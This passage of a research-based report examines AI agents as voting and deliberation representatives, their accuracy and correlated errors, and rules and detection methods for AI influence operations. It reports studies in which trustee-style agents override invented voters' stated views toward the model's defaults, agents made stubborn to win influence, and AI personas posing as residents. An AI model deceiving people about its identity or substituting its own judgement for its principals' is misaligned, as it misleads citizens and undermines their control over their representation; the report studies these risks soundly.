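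Without personas, GPT-4's ballots heavily favoured transport projects such as bicycle lanes, perhaps because the instructions described every voter as a university student. The researchers then gave each agent the priorities one student had stated in a survey. When everyone had to choose exactly five projects, a GPT-4 agent and its student had about 2.3 projects in common, judging by the reported similarity, up from 1.5 without the persona. Two random lists would have about one in common.

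But the personas made the agents vote more selfishly than the students. The students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district, and a similar share to their favourite kind of project, so they also supported many projects outside their main interests. GPT-4 agents with personas kept more closely to the interests in the survey. An agent given only what a resident wants for herself may never vote for a playground across town that she would support.

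The order of the list also changed the result. When the researchers reversed it, Llama 2's ranking had almost no relation to its earlier one. GPT-4's ranking was steadier, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up. The agents gave convincing reasons for their votes each time, so a citizen who read only her own agent's explanation would not have noticed the problem. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order.

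### A counting method that forgives mistakes

In *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version February 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras ran a much larger test. They simulated 363 elections, all based on three US presidential elections, a vote on the public budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, and a survey held before that vote. The total is so high because they counted each combination of model, ballot format, counting method and information about the voters as a separate election.

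The agents matched 84.5% of individual choices in the American elections, where there were two options and the voter's profile could include party and ideology. They matched 28% in the Aarau survey, which had five projects, and 5.7% in the actual vote, which had 33. These last two figures are the percentage of the voter's preferences between pairs of projects that the agent shared. Scores are bound to be low with 33 projects because most ballots leave most projects without support, but a random ballot would still score about 9 to 13% if the agent and the voter each backed three to five projects. The agents therefore seem to have had almost no ability to predict individual ballots in the actual vote.

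Yet the winning projects were often much the same, especially under counting methods designed to represent voters proportionally. Suppose our town has 100 residents and £10,000 to spend. A playground would cost the full £10,000 and has 60 supporters, while new benches would cost £1,000 and have 30. The usual method funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out, so it funds only the playground. Under the **method of equal shares**, each resident controls £100, which can go only to projects they voted for. The playground's supporters can raise only £6,000, so it isn't built, but ten supporters are enough to pay for the benches.

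Now suppose the benches lose half their votes because the agents are inaccurate. The benches still have 15 supporters and win. Under the usual method, a similar error could move the playground out of first place and change how the town spends its whole budget.

In the study, the winners under equal shares and a similar proportional method matched the winners from human ballots by about 70% on average, which was 31.6% higher than under the usual method. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes a match easier. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

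This shows that a good counting method can limit the damage from inaccurate agents, but not that the agents represented anyone well. In Aarau, equal shares would have kept 84% of the winning projects even if 80% of the voters had not voted. A method whose results change so little when voters are missing will also change little when agents copy them badly. The same stability means that real voters have less effect on the outcome when they change their minds.

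The best case for AI representatives concerns people who would not otherwise vote, because a rough guess at their wishes may be better than no vote at all. Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to find Aarau voters who resembled likely abstainers, for example because they had little interest in politics or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, let agents vote instead, and measured how much of the original result came back:

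recovery = (match with agents − match without them) ÷ (1 − match without them)

If the result matched the original by 80% without these voters and by 90% with their agents, the agents would have recovered 50% of the lost match (0.1 ÷ 0.2). Agents for likely abstainers recovered more than agents for randomly chosen voters did. But everyone in this test had voted and filled in two surveys, which real abstainers seldom do. An agent for someone who did neither would have much less information to use.

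### An agent that joins the debate

Representatives deliberate as well as vote. *Habermolt* describes a public website where agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

The agent first interviews the user and saves what it learns in a memory, a text file that it uses in every later deliberation. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory seems to contain enough information. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements other agents have proposed for the whole group. It can also propose a statement if an important position seems to be missing. The site combines the rankings using the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine and recalculates the winner whenever anything changes. Users can edit the memory, opinions,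 rankings and statements at any time, and they receive a weekly email with one of their agent's recent actions to review.

Users can also ask for an interview about the topic before their agent writes an opinion, which seems to produce more individual opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.649 after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial memories of their users.

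Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 written from memory. Users also chose when to be interviewed, probably on subjects where they had something particular to say, so the interviews may not have caused the whole difference. But other evidence suggests that the model prior was replacing users' own views. Opinions from agents with longer memories were no more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more distinctive either, with an average similarity of 0.747.

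The site depends on users to correct such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own software had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that most of them never looked. When a user corrects an agent's memory, its future opinions change, but its earlier opinions on similar topics do not. The user has to fix those by hand, which takes more work the more the agent has done.

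The statements that win can also be too vague to act on. The developers compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two language models judge the results. The site's own method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a government could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The developers conclude that agents didn't recognise these specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed. One found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary 26% of the time, and the other 87%. A trade-off between being specific and being representative is plausible, but ten deliberations with judges who disagreed this much don't establish it.

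### Which agents get their way?

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind studied what gives an agent influence over a group. They first had agents representing simulated people draft rules on AI swarms, but all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible moment because the agents already agreed. To create disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

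They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to what each simulated person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (the sum of the four differences, in percentage points)

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% but got 25% for each priority would have differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity would be 80.

In 5,947 of these deliberations, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the percentages they wanted. Exaggerating those percentages also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Arguing with logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least.

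The experiment included nearly 30,000 agents, enough to detect very small effects, so statistical significance doesn't mean that a stubborn agent dominates a discussion. But the effects favor stubborn agents, which gives every user a reason to make their agent stubborn. If everyone did so, nobody would gain an advantage and the group would lose the cooperation that makes deliberation useful. The researchers set each agent's cooperativeness at random, so their results don't show what happens when all users make their agents stubborn.

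The difference between models could make political influence unequal. A resident with an expensive agent and one with a free agent would each have one vote, but if agents also write the proposals, the expensive agent may have more influence over what people vote on. Companies could then sell political influence without anyone breaking a rule.

People also have to decide how much to tell their agents. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this with game theory. In their model, two people each have an agent, and the group's decision is the average of what the two agents say. On average, an agent says

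λ × the person's true view + (1 − λ) × the model's default view,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose that 0 means closing the high street to cars, 1 means keeping it open, and the model's default is 0.5. A shopkeeper whose true view is 0.9 and who tells her agent enough to make λ 0.5 will have an agent that argues for 0.7.

Chen and colleagues prove that people in conflict reveal more to their agents than people who agree. If the shopkeeper's neighbour also wants cars on the street, she can say little, because his agent will push for the outcome she wants. If he wants the street closed, she has a reason to reveal more, because his agent will push for the opposite. Someone close enough to the model's default need not reveal anything, while people far from it must spend time and give up privacy to be represented. If conservatives are further from the default than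 liberals, they would have to do more work for the same representation. This result is theoretical, and nobody has tested whether people behave this way with real agents.

### What people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues also recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself, using their answers and four mock interviews.

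Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking directly, but this figure comes from the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures. The same calculation gives 58% and 40% on the other two. Agents did better on fairness, closing 82% of the gap, and people rated the agents' discussions about as fair as those in which they spoke themselves.

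Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. But their views on accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves, so a more accurate agent might not have satisfied them either. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion". Another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with more assertive agents liked being represented more, which supports the worry that users would choose stubborn agents.

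Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine that discussion, because nobody in the experiment talked with other people. They were also paid to take part. An agent might appeal more to someone who would have to give up an evening for a town meeting, and less to someone with a strong stake in the result.

### Why a thousand agents may count as five

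If every citizen had an agent, the number of agents could protect against their individual mistakes under certain conditions. The Condorcet jury theorem, the general form of Condorcet's 1785 result, gives those conditions. If independent voters each find the right answer with the same probability p, then as the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% when p is above one half and zero when p is below one half.

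The theorem assumes independence because a large group does well only when its members' mistakes cancel out. If a thousand agents all make the same mistake because they run on the same model, the majority vote will be wrong too.

Statisticians describe how strongly votes depend on one another by their correlation, r, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for identical ones. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance

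(v ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average of m independent votes would have variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 agents and r = 0.2, m is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. A million agents would also count as about 5, because m cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

A correlation of 0.2 is easy to overlook. If two agents are each right 60% of the time, both will be right 36% of the time when they are independent and 41% of the time when their correlation is 0.2. But the majority of 1,001 independent agents with this accuracy would almost always be right, while the majority of five would be right only 68% of the time.

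A shared source can make the result worse still. Suppose that each agent copies its answer from the same source 45% of the time and otherwise judges for itself, and that the source and the agents' own judgements are each right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two agents' answers is then 0.45², or about 0.2. When the source is wrong, each agent has only a 33% chance of being right (0.55 × 0.6), so the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong too. Overall, the majority is right about 60% of the time, no more often than one agent alone.

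No study has measured r for AI representatives. The similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that r isn't zero, but similarity of wording doesn't measure it. Many political votes also have no right answer. If two neighbours' agents both vote for a bus route because both neighbours want it, the agents are representing them correctly. The danger in such a vote is that agents misrepresent people in the same direction. Suppose that 520 residents want to close the high street and 480 don't. If a tenth of the agents on each side vote against their residents' wishes, closure still wins by 516 to 484. If a tenth of the supporters' agents do so and none of the opponents' agents do, closure loses by 468 to 532.

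Giving citizens a choice of models would help if the models made different mistakes. But the agents that Habermolt's users ran themselves are one reason to think that models may not differ much.

### Should an agent obey or use its judgement?

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgement as well as his work. Political theorists call a representative who acts on their own judgement a **trustee**, and one who does what the voters want a **delegate**. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles, using 100 invented American voters.

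As a delegate, the model predicted how a voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the voter, on a scale from 0 to 100. One version combined short-term and long-term estimates:

value = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

Suppose that closing the high street scores 30 for a shopkeeper in the short term and 80 in the long term, while keeping it open scores 60 and 40. If α, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.5, closure wins by 55 to 50. If α is 0.8, keeping it open wins by 56 to 40. Whoever sets α can therefore decide the shopkeeper's vote even though her scores stay the same.

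On contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that emphasised the long term voted more like the model did by default, when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration was 59% among delegates and 92% among trustees. The table shows how often votes on contested subjects matched the model's default.

| Invented voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
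| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. The researchers see this as a possible benefit. But the models' default answers already matched the experts on all five, so a trustee that simply voted for the default would also have agreed with them. A better test would use questions on which experts agree but the model's default answer is wrong. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the trustees had served their interests.

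The delegate design has a weakness too. Tomas might oppose closing the street because he believes it would stop deliveries, when the plan exempts vans before nine. A delegate would still vote against the closure. A trustee would correct his mistake, but might also override an opinion that wasn't a mistake. The agent could instead tell Tomas about the exemption and ask him again, which respects his judgement but uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

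### What is lost even if the agents are accurate

Democracies already depend on delegation. Citizens elect representatives, join unions that negotiate for them and hire lawyers to argue for them. Delegation is therefore not undemocratic in itself, but an agent that votes for a citizen would take over decisions that elected representatives leave to voters.

One of these is participation. Suppose the town has never listened to the tenants of one estate, and the council now runs an agent for each of them. Their views would be counted, but the tenants would not have met any councillors or learned how to press a demand. The council could also claim to have included them, which might make real inclusion less likely.

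Deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The small difference suggests that reading a discussion may have much of the effect of joining one. But some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely divide a budget the same way twice. The result also may not apply to Habermolt, because the experiment's participants had just followed the whole process, while Habermolt's users are absent from most of their agents' deliberations.

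Lazar and Manuali argue that losers must be able to see how a decision was reached. Their objection to AI mediators applies even more strongly to agents that vote. A tenant couldn't find out why a model had turned her interview into a vote against the bus route, and publishing the model's internal numbers wouldn't help her. The objection is weaker if the agent only advises or argues. An agent could tell a tenant that the council is about to discuss her estate, help her write an objection and leave the vote to her.

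*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying AI representatives in companies first. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them without knowing what they want. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. Under the proposal, a model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a motion, and the fund would weight that probability by the size of the investment. Researchers could compare the estimates with investors' real votes to see whose agents are inaccurate.

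Their word for such representatives, "incorruptible", is too generous given Gudiño-Rosero's attacks and the effects of stubborn instructions. They also warn that investors might stop paying attention once an agent votes for them. A trial could measure this by following investors with and without agents for several years and testing how much each group knows about the companies it invests in. If a trial goes badly, investors can leave the fund more easily than citizens can leave a town whose agents have misrepresented them.

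## Which rules and safeguards exist, and which are proposed?

No country lets an AI agent cast a citizen's vote, and few laws mention agents that argue about politics. As of December 2026, the rules that apply to these agents mostly require disclosure, for example that a chatbot is a machine or that a party paid for an advertisement. Companies and campaigns that want to stay within the law have a reason to comply, but someone running dozens of false identities does not, so most of the newer proposals aim to make such identities easier to find or more expensive to maintain.

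### What needs a label in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use, and deployers, who use one for anything other than private purposes. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

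The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, list social media bots among the systems that must identify themselves. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. An AI agent posing as a baker on a town forum would break these rules. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use counts as a provider, so the duty applies even if it starts from a free open-weight model.

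AI-written text needs no label if a person has checked its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The responsible person or organisation must publish contact details, so a party's press office can use this exemption but a hidden propagandist can't. Systems built solely for scientific research are also exempt, so the AI Act alone might not prevent another experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView, though research ethics rules would still apply.

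The exemption for personal use changed while the Commission was drafting the guidelines. According to Conventus Law, an earlier draft denied it to someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise the mayor's policies. Under the final text, deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media are exempt. This protects ordinary people who mock politicians, but it also helps an operator whose unpaid supporters post deepfakes.

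Agents can also influence people without writing anything. Before the guidelines came out, GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argued that people could mistake agents' likes and shares for genuine opinion, and that it was unclear whether Article 50 covered them. The guidelines clarify this only a little. They define interaction as a two-way exchange but add that it can include actions that draw a human response. A reply to Tomas clearly counts as interaction under this definition, but likes may not, even in large numbers.

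Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images and sound. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market in August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Marks in text are fragile because another model can remove them by rephrasing the text. Platforms that only distribute content have no labelling duty under the AI Act, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

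### Systems meant to influence a vote

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. One high-risk category covers systems intended to influence elections or referendums, or how people vote in them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

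The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of systems in this category, such as chatbots that campaigns build to persuade voters, apps that match voters with parties, and software that targets political advertisements. The category excludes objective opinion research, academic models of elections, neutral chatbots run for election authorities, and tools that only draft campaign material.

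Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system that could sway voters is high-risk only if it is meant to do so, according to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026. The stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues built would probably fall outside the category, because it argued about basic income and no election or referendum was at stake. An unintended slant, such as one from training data, would fall outside it too.

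General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The draft seems to treat one as a voter advice app if it has no safeguard against giving such advice. A chatbot that declines to recommend candidates and gives only neutral information is not high-risk. EPD wants the final guidelines to state this explicitly and explain which safeguards are enough. Companies would then have a strong incentive to make their chatbots refuse to recommend candidates. Refusals would limit how far a slanted model could steer voters, but they would also make chatbots less useful to voters like Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor to compare.

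EPD also wants the category to include software that analyses voter data when the results are used for targeted messages. At present such software can fall outside the category because voters never see its output. Software that a campaign uses to test slogans on simulated voters falls outside it for the same reason.

### Very large platforms and paid messages

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks to elections, among other things. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, EU commissioner Michael McGrath has said these risks include coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook is therefore partly responsible for dealing with a swarm of AI agents on its platform. A town forum is far too small for these duties to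 apply.

The Digital Services Act began to reach chatbots in 2026. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI will have to assess risks, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). But the designation covers ChatGPT's search function, so it is uncertain how far these duties extend to answers the model gives without searching the web.

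The European Commission is also revising its election guidelines for these companies. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* sets out plans to cover generative AI, make recommender systems safer and protect candidates better. The consultation closed on 23 November, and the revision is still a draft.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor, and advertisers need a person's explicit consent before using personal data to target that person online. The regulation would cover a persona that a party pays to promote its candidate, but not an unpaid citizen's own opinion. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. Campaigns that can no longer buy advertisements from them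 have more reason to seek attention through unpaid posts, whose source is harder to identify.

### State laws and free speech in the United States

The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, so its rules come mainly from the states. Bode and Groome report that the political scientist Lia Merivaki urged state and local governments to act themselves. Some older federal rules do apply. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, after robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. An agent therefore often needs voters' consent before phoning them, but not before writing to them online.

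California's bot law, passed in 2018, comes closest to covering the false baker. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote if the operator intends to mislead people about whether it is artificial and to deceive them about the content of its messages. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law applies only on sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors and puts no duty on the sites themselves. It defines a bot as an account with no posts, or almost none, produced by a person. Most influence operations that AI companies have caught relied on human staff, who might argue that their accounts weren't bots.

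More than half of the states also have laws on deceptive AI media in elections. Most require a label or ban such media for a period before the vote. They typically cover fake images, audio or video of real candidates, so a language model that poses as a baker and makes honest arguments about deliveries would not violate them.

These laws are vulnerable in court because the First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, in cases that began with a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement. One law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content, and the judge found that it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users'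 posts. The other restricted people from distributing such content, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment.

A rule that makes bots identify themselves is easier to defend than a ban on falsehoods, because the operator can still publish the same message. But requiring bots to name the person behind them, as the EU guidelines expect, would raise a further problem in the United States, because the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as such at an early stage of a lawsuit.

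### China and Brazil

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further than the EU's because they also apply to platforms. AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. This would make a swarm harder to operate. But Chinese law also requires people to register with platforms under their real names and public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the state can use the same system to find dissidents and keep chatbots' answers favourable to it. The rules did not stop an operation apparently run by Chinese law enforcement from using fake accounts abroad.

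In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court, which writes the detailed rules for campaigns, banned deepfakes in campaigning and required labels on other AI-made material. It also barred campaigns from using chatbots or avatars to simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person. Candidates who break the deepfake ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. These penalties are a much stronger deterrent than a fine, but they apply only to candidates.

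### Where the gaps are

| Rule | Autonomous persona | Biased chatbot | AI representative | Simulated poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, disclosure | Covered, if anyone can find the operator | Must identify itself as AI, but may be biased | Must disclose whom it acts for when dealing with people | Published AI-written text needs a label unless a person has reviewed it |
| AI Act, high-risk (from December 2027) | Covered if meant to influence a vote | Covered if meant to influence a vote, and possibly if it gives voting advice | Unclear | Not covered if it only informs |
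| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must reduce the risk | ChatGPT's search function, from the end of December 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| EU political advertising rules | Covered if part of a paid or party campaign | Covered only if it carries political advertising | Not covered | Not covered unless used as advertising |
| California's bot law | Covered if it hides that it is a bot in order to deceive voters | Not covered if it is openly a chatbot | Not covered if it is openly a bot | Not covered |
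| US state deepfake laws | Covered only if it uses fake media | Covered only if it makes or spreads fake media | Not covered | Not covered |

Simulated polls are subject to the fewest rules, although they could mislead voters as much as false personas could. A newspaper can publish a forecast based on 100,000 simulated residents without telling readers how often the same simulator has been wrong. Researchers have proposed audits for simulations, but these would be voluntary.

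The rules have a different gap for AI representatives. The high-risk category covers systems that influence how people vote, but an agent that votes in someone's place replaces that person's vote more than it influences it. The disclosure rules also don't cover messages that agents exchange only with one another, as they mostly do on Habermolt, unless the output is meant to reach people.

### Catching coordination

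If an operator ignores the rules, someone else has to find its accounts. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. Software would compare accounts' timing, wording and links, and flag groups that are too similar to be acting independently. A platform could then act against forty fake accounts posing as bakers without deciding whether cars belong on the high street. The researchers also want platforms to run these detectors continuously and outsiders to audit them.

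But real campaigners coordinate too. A residents' association may send its members a suggested text and ask them all to post it on the evening before the council meets. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and the following detector:

| Accounts | Number | Share the detector flags | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Members of real campaigns | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
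| Everyone else | 97,000 | 0.5% | 485 |

The detector finds 90% of the swarm and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of real people. Yet 885 of the 1,785 flagged accounts, almost half, belong to real people, because real people outnumber the swarm by 99 to 1. If the swarm had only 100 accounts, about 9% of the flags would be correct. The errors fall mostly on active citizens, and a campaigner is 40 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged.

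If a stricter setting caught only half of the 1,000 swarm accounts but flagged just 2% of campaigners and 0.05% of everyone else, about 85% of the detector's flags would be correct. However, 500 fake accounts would stay online. A platform might sensibly use a loose setting to choose accounts for investigation and a strict one to suspend them. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to tell people promptly when an account is flagged and to let them contest it.

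Operators will also adapt. They could train agents to imitate the rhythm of a real campaign, so that a detector can't catch more of the swarm without also flagging more real campaigners. The researchers suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms in advance. This takes few resources, but simulated swarms may behave differently from real ones. The simulated campaigners in Orlando and colleagues' study wrote very similar posts because nobody had told them to hide, so a detector trained on them would learn to catch careless operators.

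Another proposal is optional "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them or rank them lower. This would leave the final decision to users rather than the platform, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could submit false reports that clear its own posts and flag its opponents'.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask suspicious accounts for proof that a person owns them. It is possible to give such proof without revealing a name, using what a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues called a personhood credential. It would work roughly like this:

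1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that Tomas is a real person who has no credential yet.
2. It puts a digital credential on his phone.
3. When Tomas joins the forum, his phone produces a mathematical proof that he holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
4. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for Tomas on this forum but different on every other site.

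The forum can use the code to stop Tomas from opening a second account, but can't learn his name or recognise him elsewhere. If the system works, even the issuer can't tell which forum account is his. Someone running forty baker accounts would need forty people's credentials.

This would limit the number of accounts but not what people do with them. Tomas could let an agent write all his posts, or rent his credential to someone else. At a hypothetical price of $10 a month each, 5,000 rented credentials would cost $600,000 a year, which would stop a prankster but perhaps not a government. A government that issues credentials could also issue them to people who don't exist.

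Schroeder and colleagues list other drawbacks of verifying users. Millions of internet users have no identity document, biometric checks such as eye scans create new privacy risks, and thieves can take over verified accounts. They favour verified but anonymous posting, with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts. They also mention symbolic subscription fees. A fee of a dollar a month would cost the operator of 5,000 accounts $60,000 a year, but it would also put off people for whom a dollar matters or who can't pay online.

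A badge that anyone can buy is the weakest form of verification, and it makes an account with a false identity more convincing. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X sold its blue checkmark without properly checking who was behind the accounts.

### Opening platforms to outsiders

Most of what is known about recent influence operations comes from companies that chose what to publish. Researchers need both the posts and data on who saw them to learn whether an operation reached anyone outside its own circle. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study risks such as election interference. The fine against X was also partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

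Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence, share limited data in ways that protect users' privacy, and publish verified reports of incidents. An impartial international body could investigate serious cases that cross borders. Regulators could use the reports when deciding on penalties, but the observatory could not impose any itself.

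The observatory could help by combining evidence that is split between companies. OpenAI may see an operation's prompts, X its posts, and a regional newspaper the emails from a fake journalist. Someone who has all of these has a better chance of telling whether the operation worked. However, the proposal relies on platforms to supply data and on the public to accept the observatory as impartial. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which did similar work, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation by Republicans who accused it of helping to censor conservatives. A new observatory could expect the same treatment whenever it reported an operation that favoured one party.

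### Taking away the money

Because fake accounts raise platforms' activity figures, Schroeder and colleagues suggest making fake engagement less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that a swarm spreads, discount artificial engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse. The researchers insist that the rules cover parties, officeholders and their contractors, because domestic politicians are major sources of manipulation.

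This approach would hurt firms such as Doublespeed, which sell fake influence, and people who earn advertising revenue from political outrage. It would do little against a police unit with a state budget. Discounting artificial engagement in rankings is more promising because it reduces an operation's reach whatever its motive, but it depends on the same imperfect detectors.

The researchers also consider "defensive agents" that would answer a swarm with openly labelled corrections, which they call perhaps their most perilous proposal. A government could use such agents to drown out its critics while claiming to fight manipulation. Even agents used honestly would add to the mass of artificial text if they answered every suspicious post.

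### What AI companies promise, and what auditors find

The companies' own rules are stricter than most laws. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its models for political campaigning or election interference, and Anthropic's forbid deceiving voters or targeting them individually. Both companies ban accounts that break these rules and publish reports about some of those accounts. But a policy may not change what a model does. None of the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first persuasion experiment refused to argue the political side it was given.

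Companies also test their models for political balance. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that uses paired requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican policy. A model scored well if it gave both requests the same quality of help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 94% of the pairs evenly, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, though it checked the results with other models. The test covers American politics, and a model can treat both parties evenly while giving inaccurate answers.

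OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If politics comes up in about 6% of them, as it did in Anthropic's September analysis of Claude, the rate would be closer to 0.2% of political answers. Bias would also do the most harm in races few people ask about, such as one for county judge, and an average over millions of answers would barely reflect it.

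Outside audits have often found problems that the companies' safeguards missed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in September 2026 Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms. A month later, their chatbots repeated the fabricated accusation against James Talarico. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested ChatGPT and Gemini during the 2026 Hungarian election and found their guidance frequently "unreliable" and "inconsistent", according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). Democracy Reporting International also found inaccurate electoral information when it audited popular chatbots during the German federal election.

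Some results are better. Bode and Groome describe a Brennan Center study in which six chatbots did well at rejecting conspiracy theories about elections. In the separate audit that found 92 to 95% of practical answers accurate, some models refused to answer election questions at all. Refusing avoids misleading voters about details such as the polling date, but leaves their questions unanswered. Bode and Groome also report a large communication gap between AI companies and the officials who run American elections. Closing it might be one of the cheapest safeguards, since the officials are the first to know when a polling station moves.

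### Who should have the power to decide?

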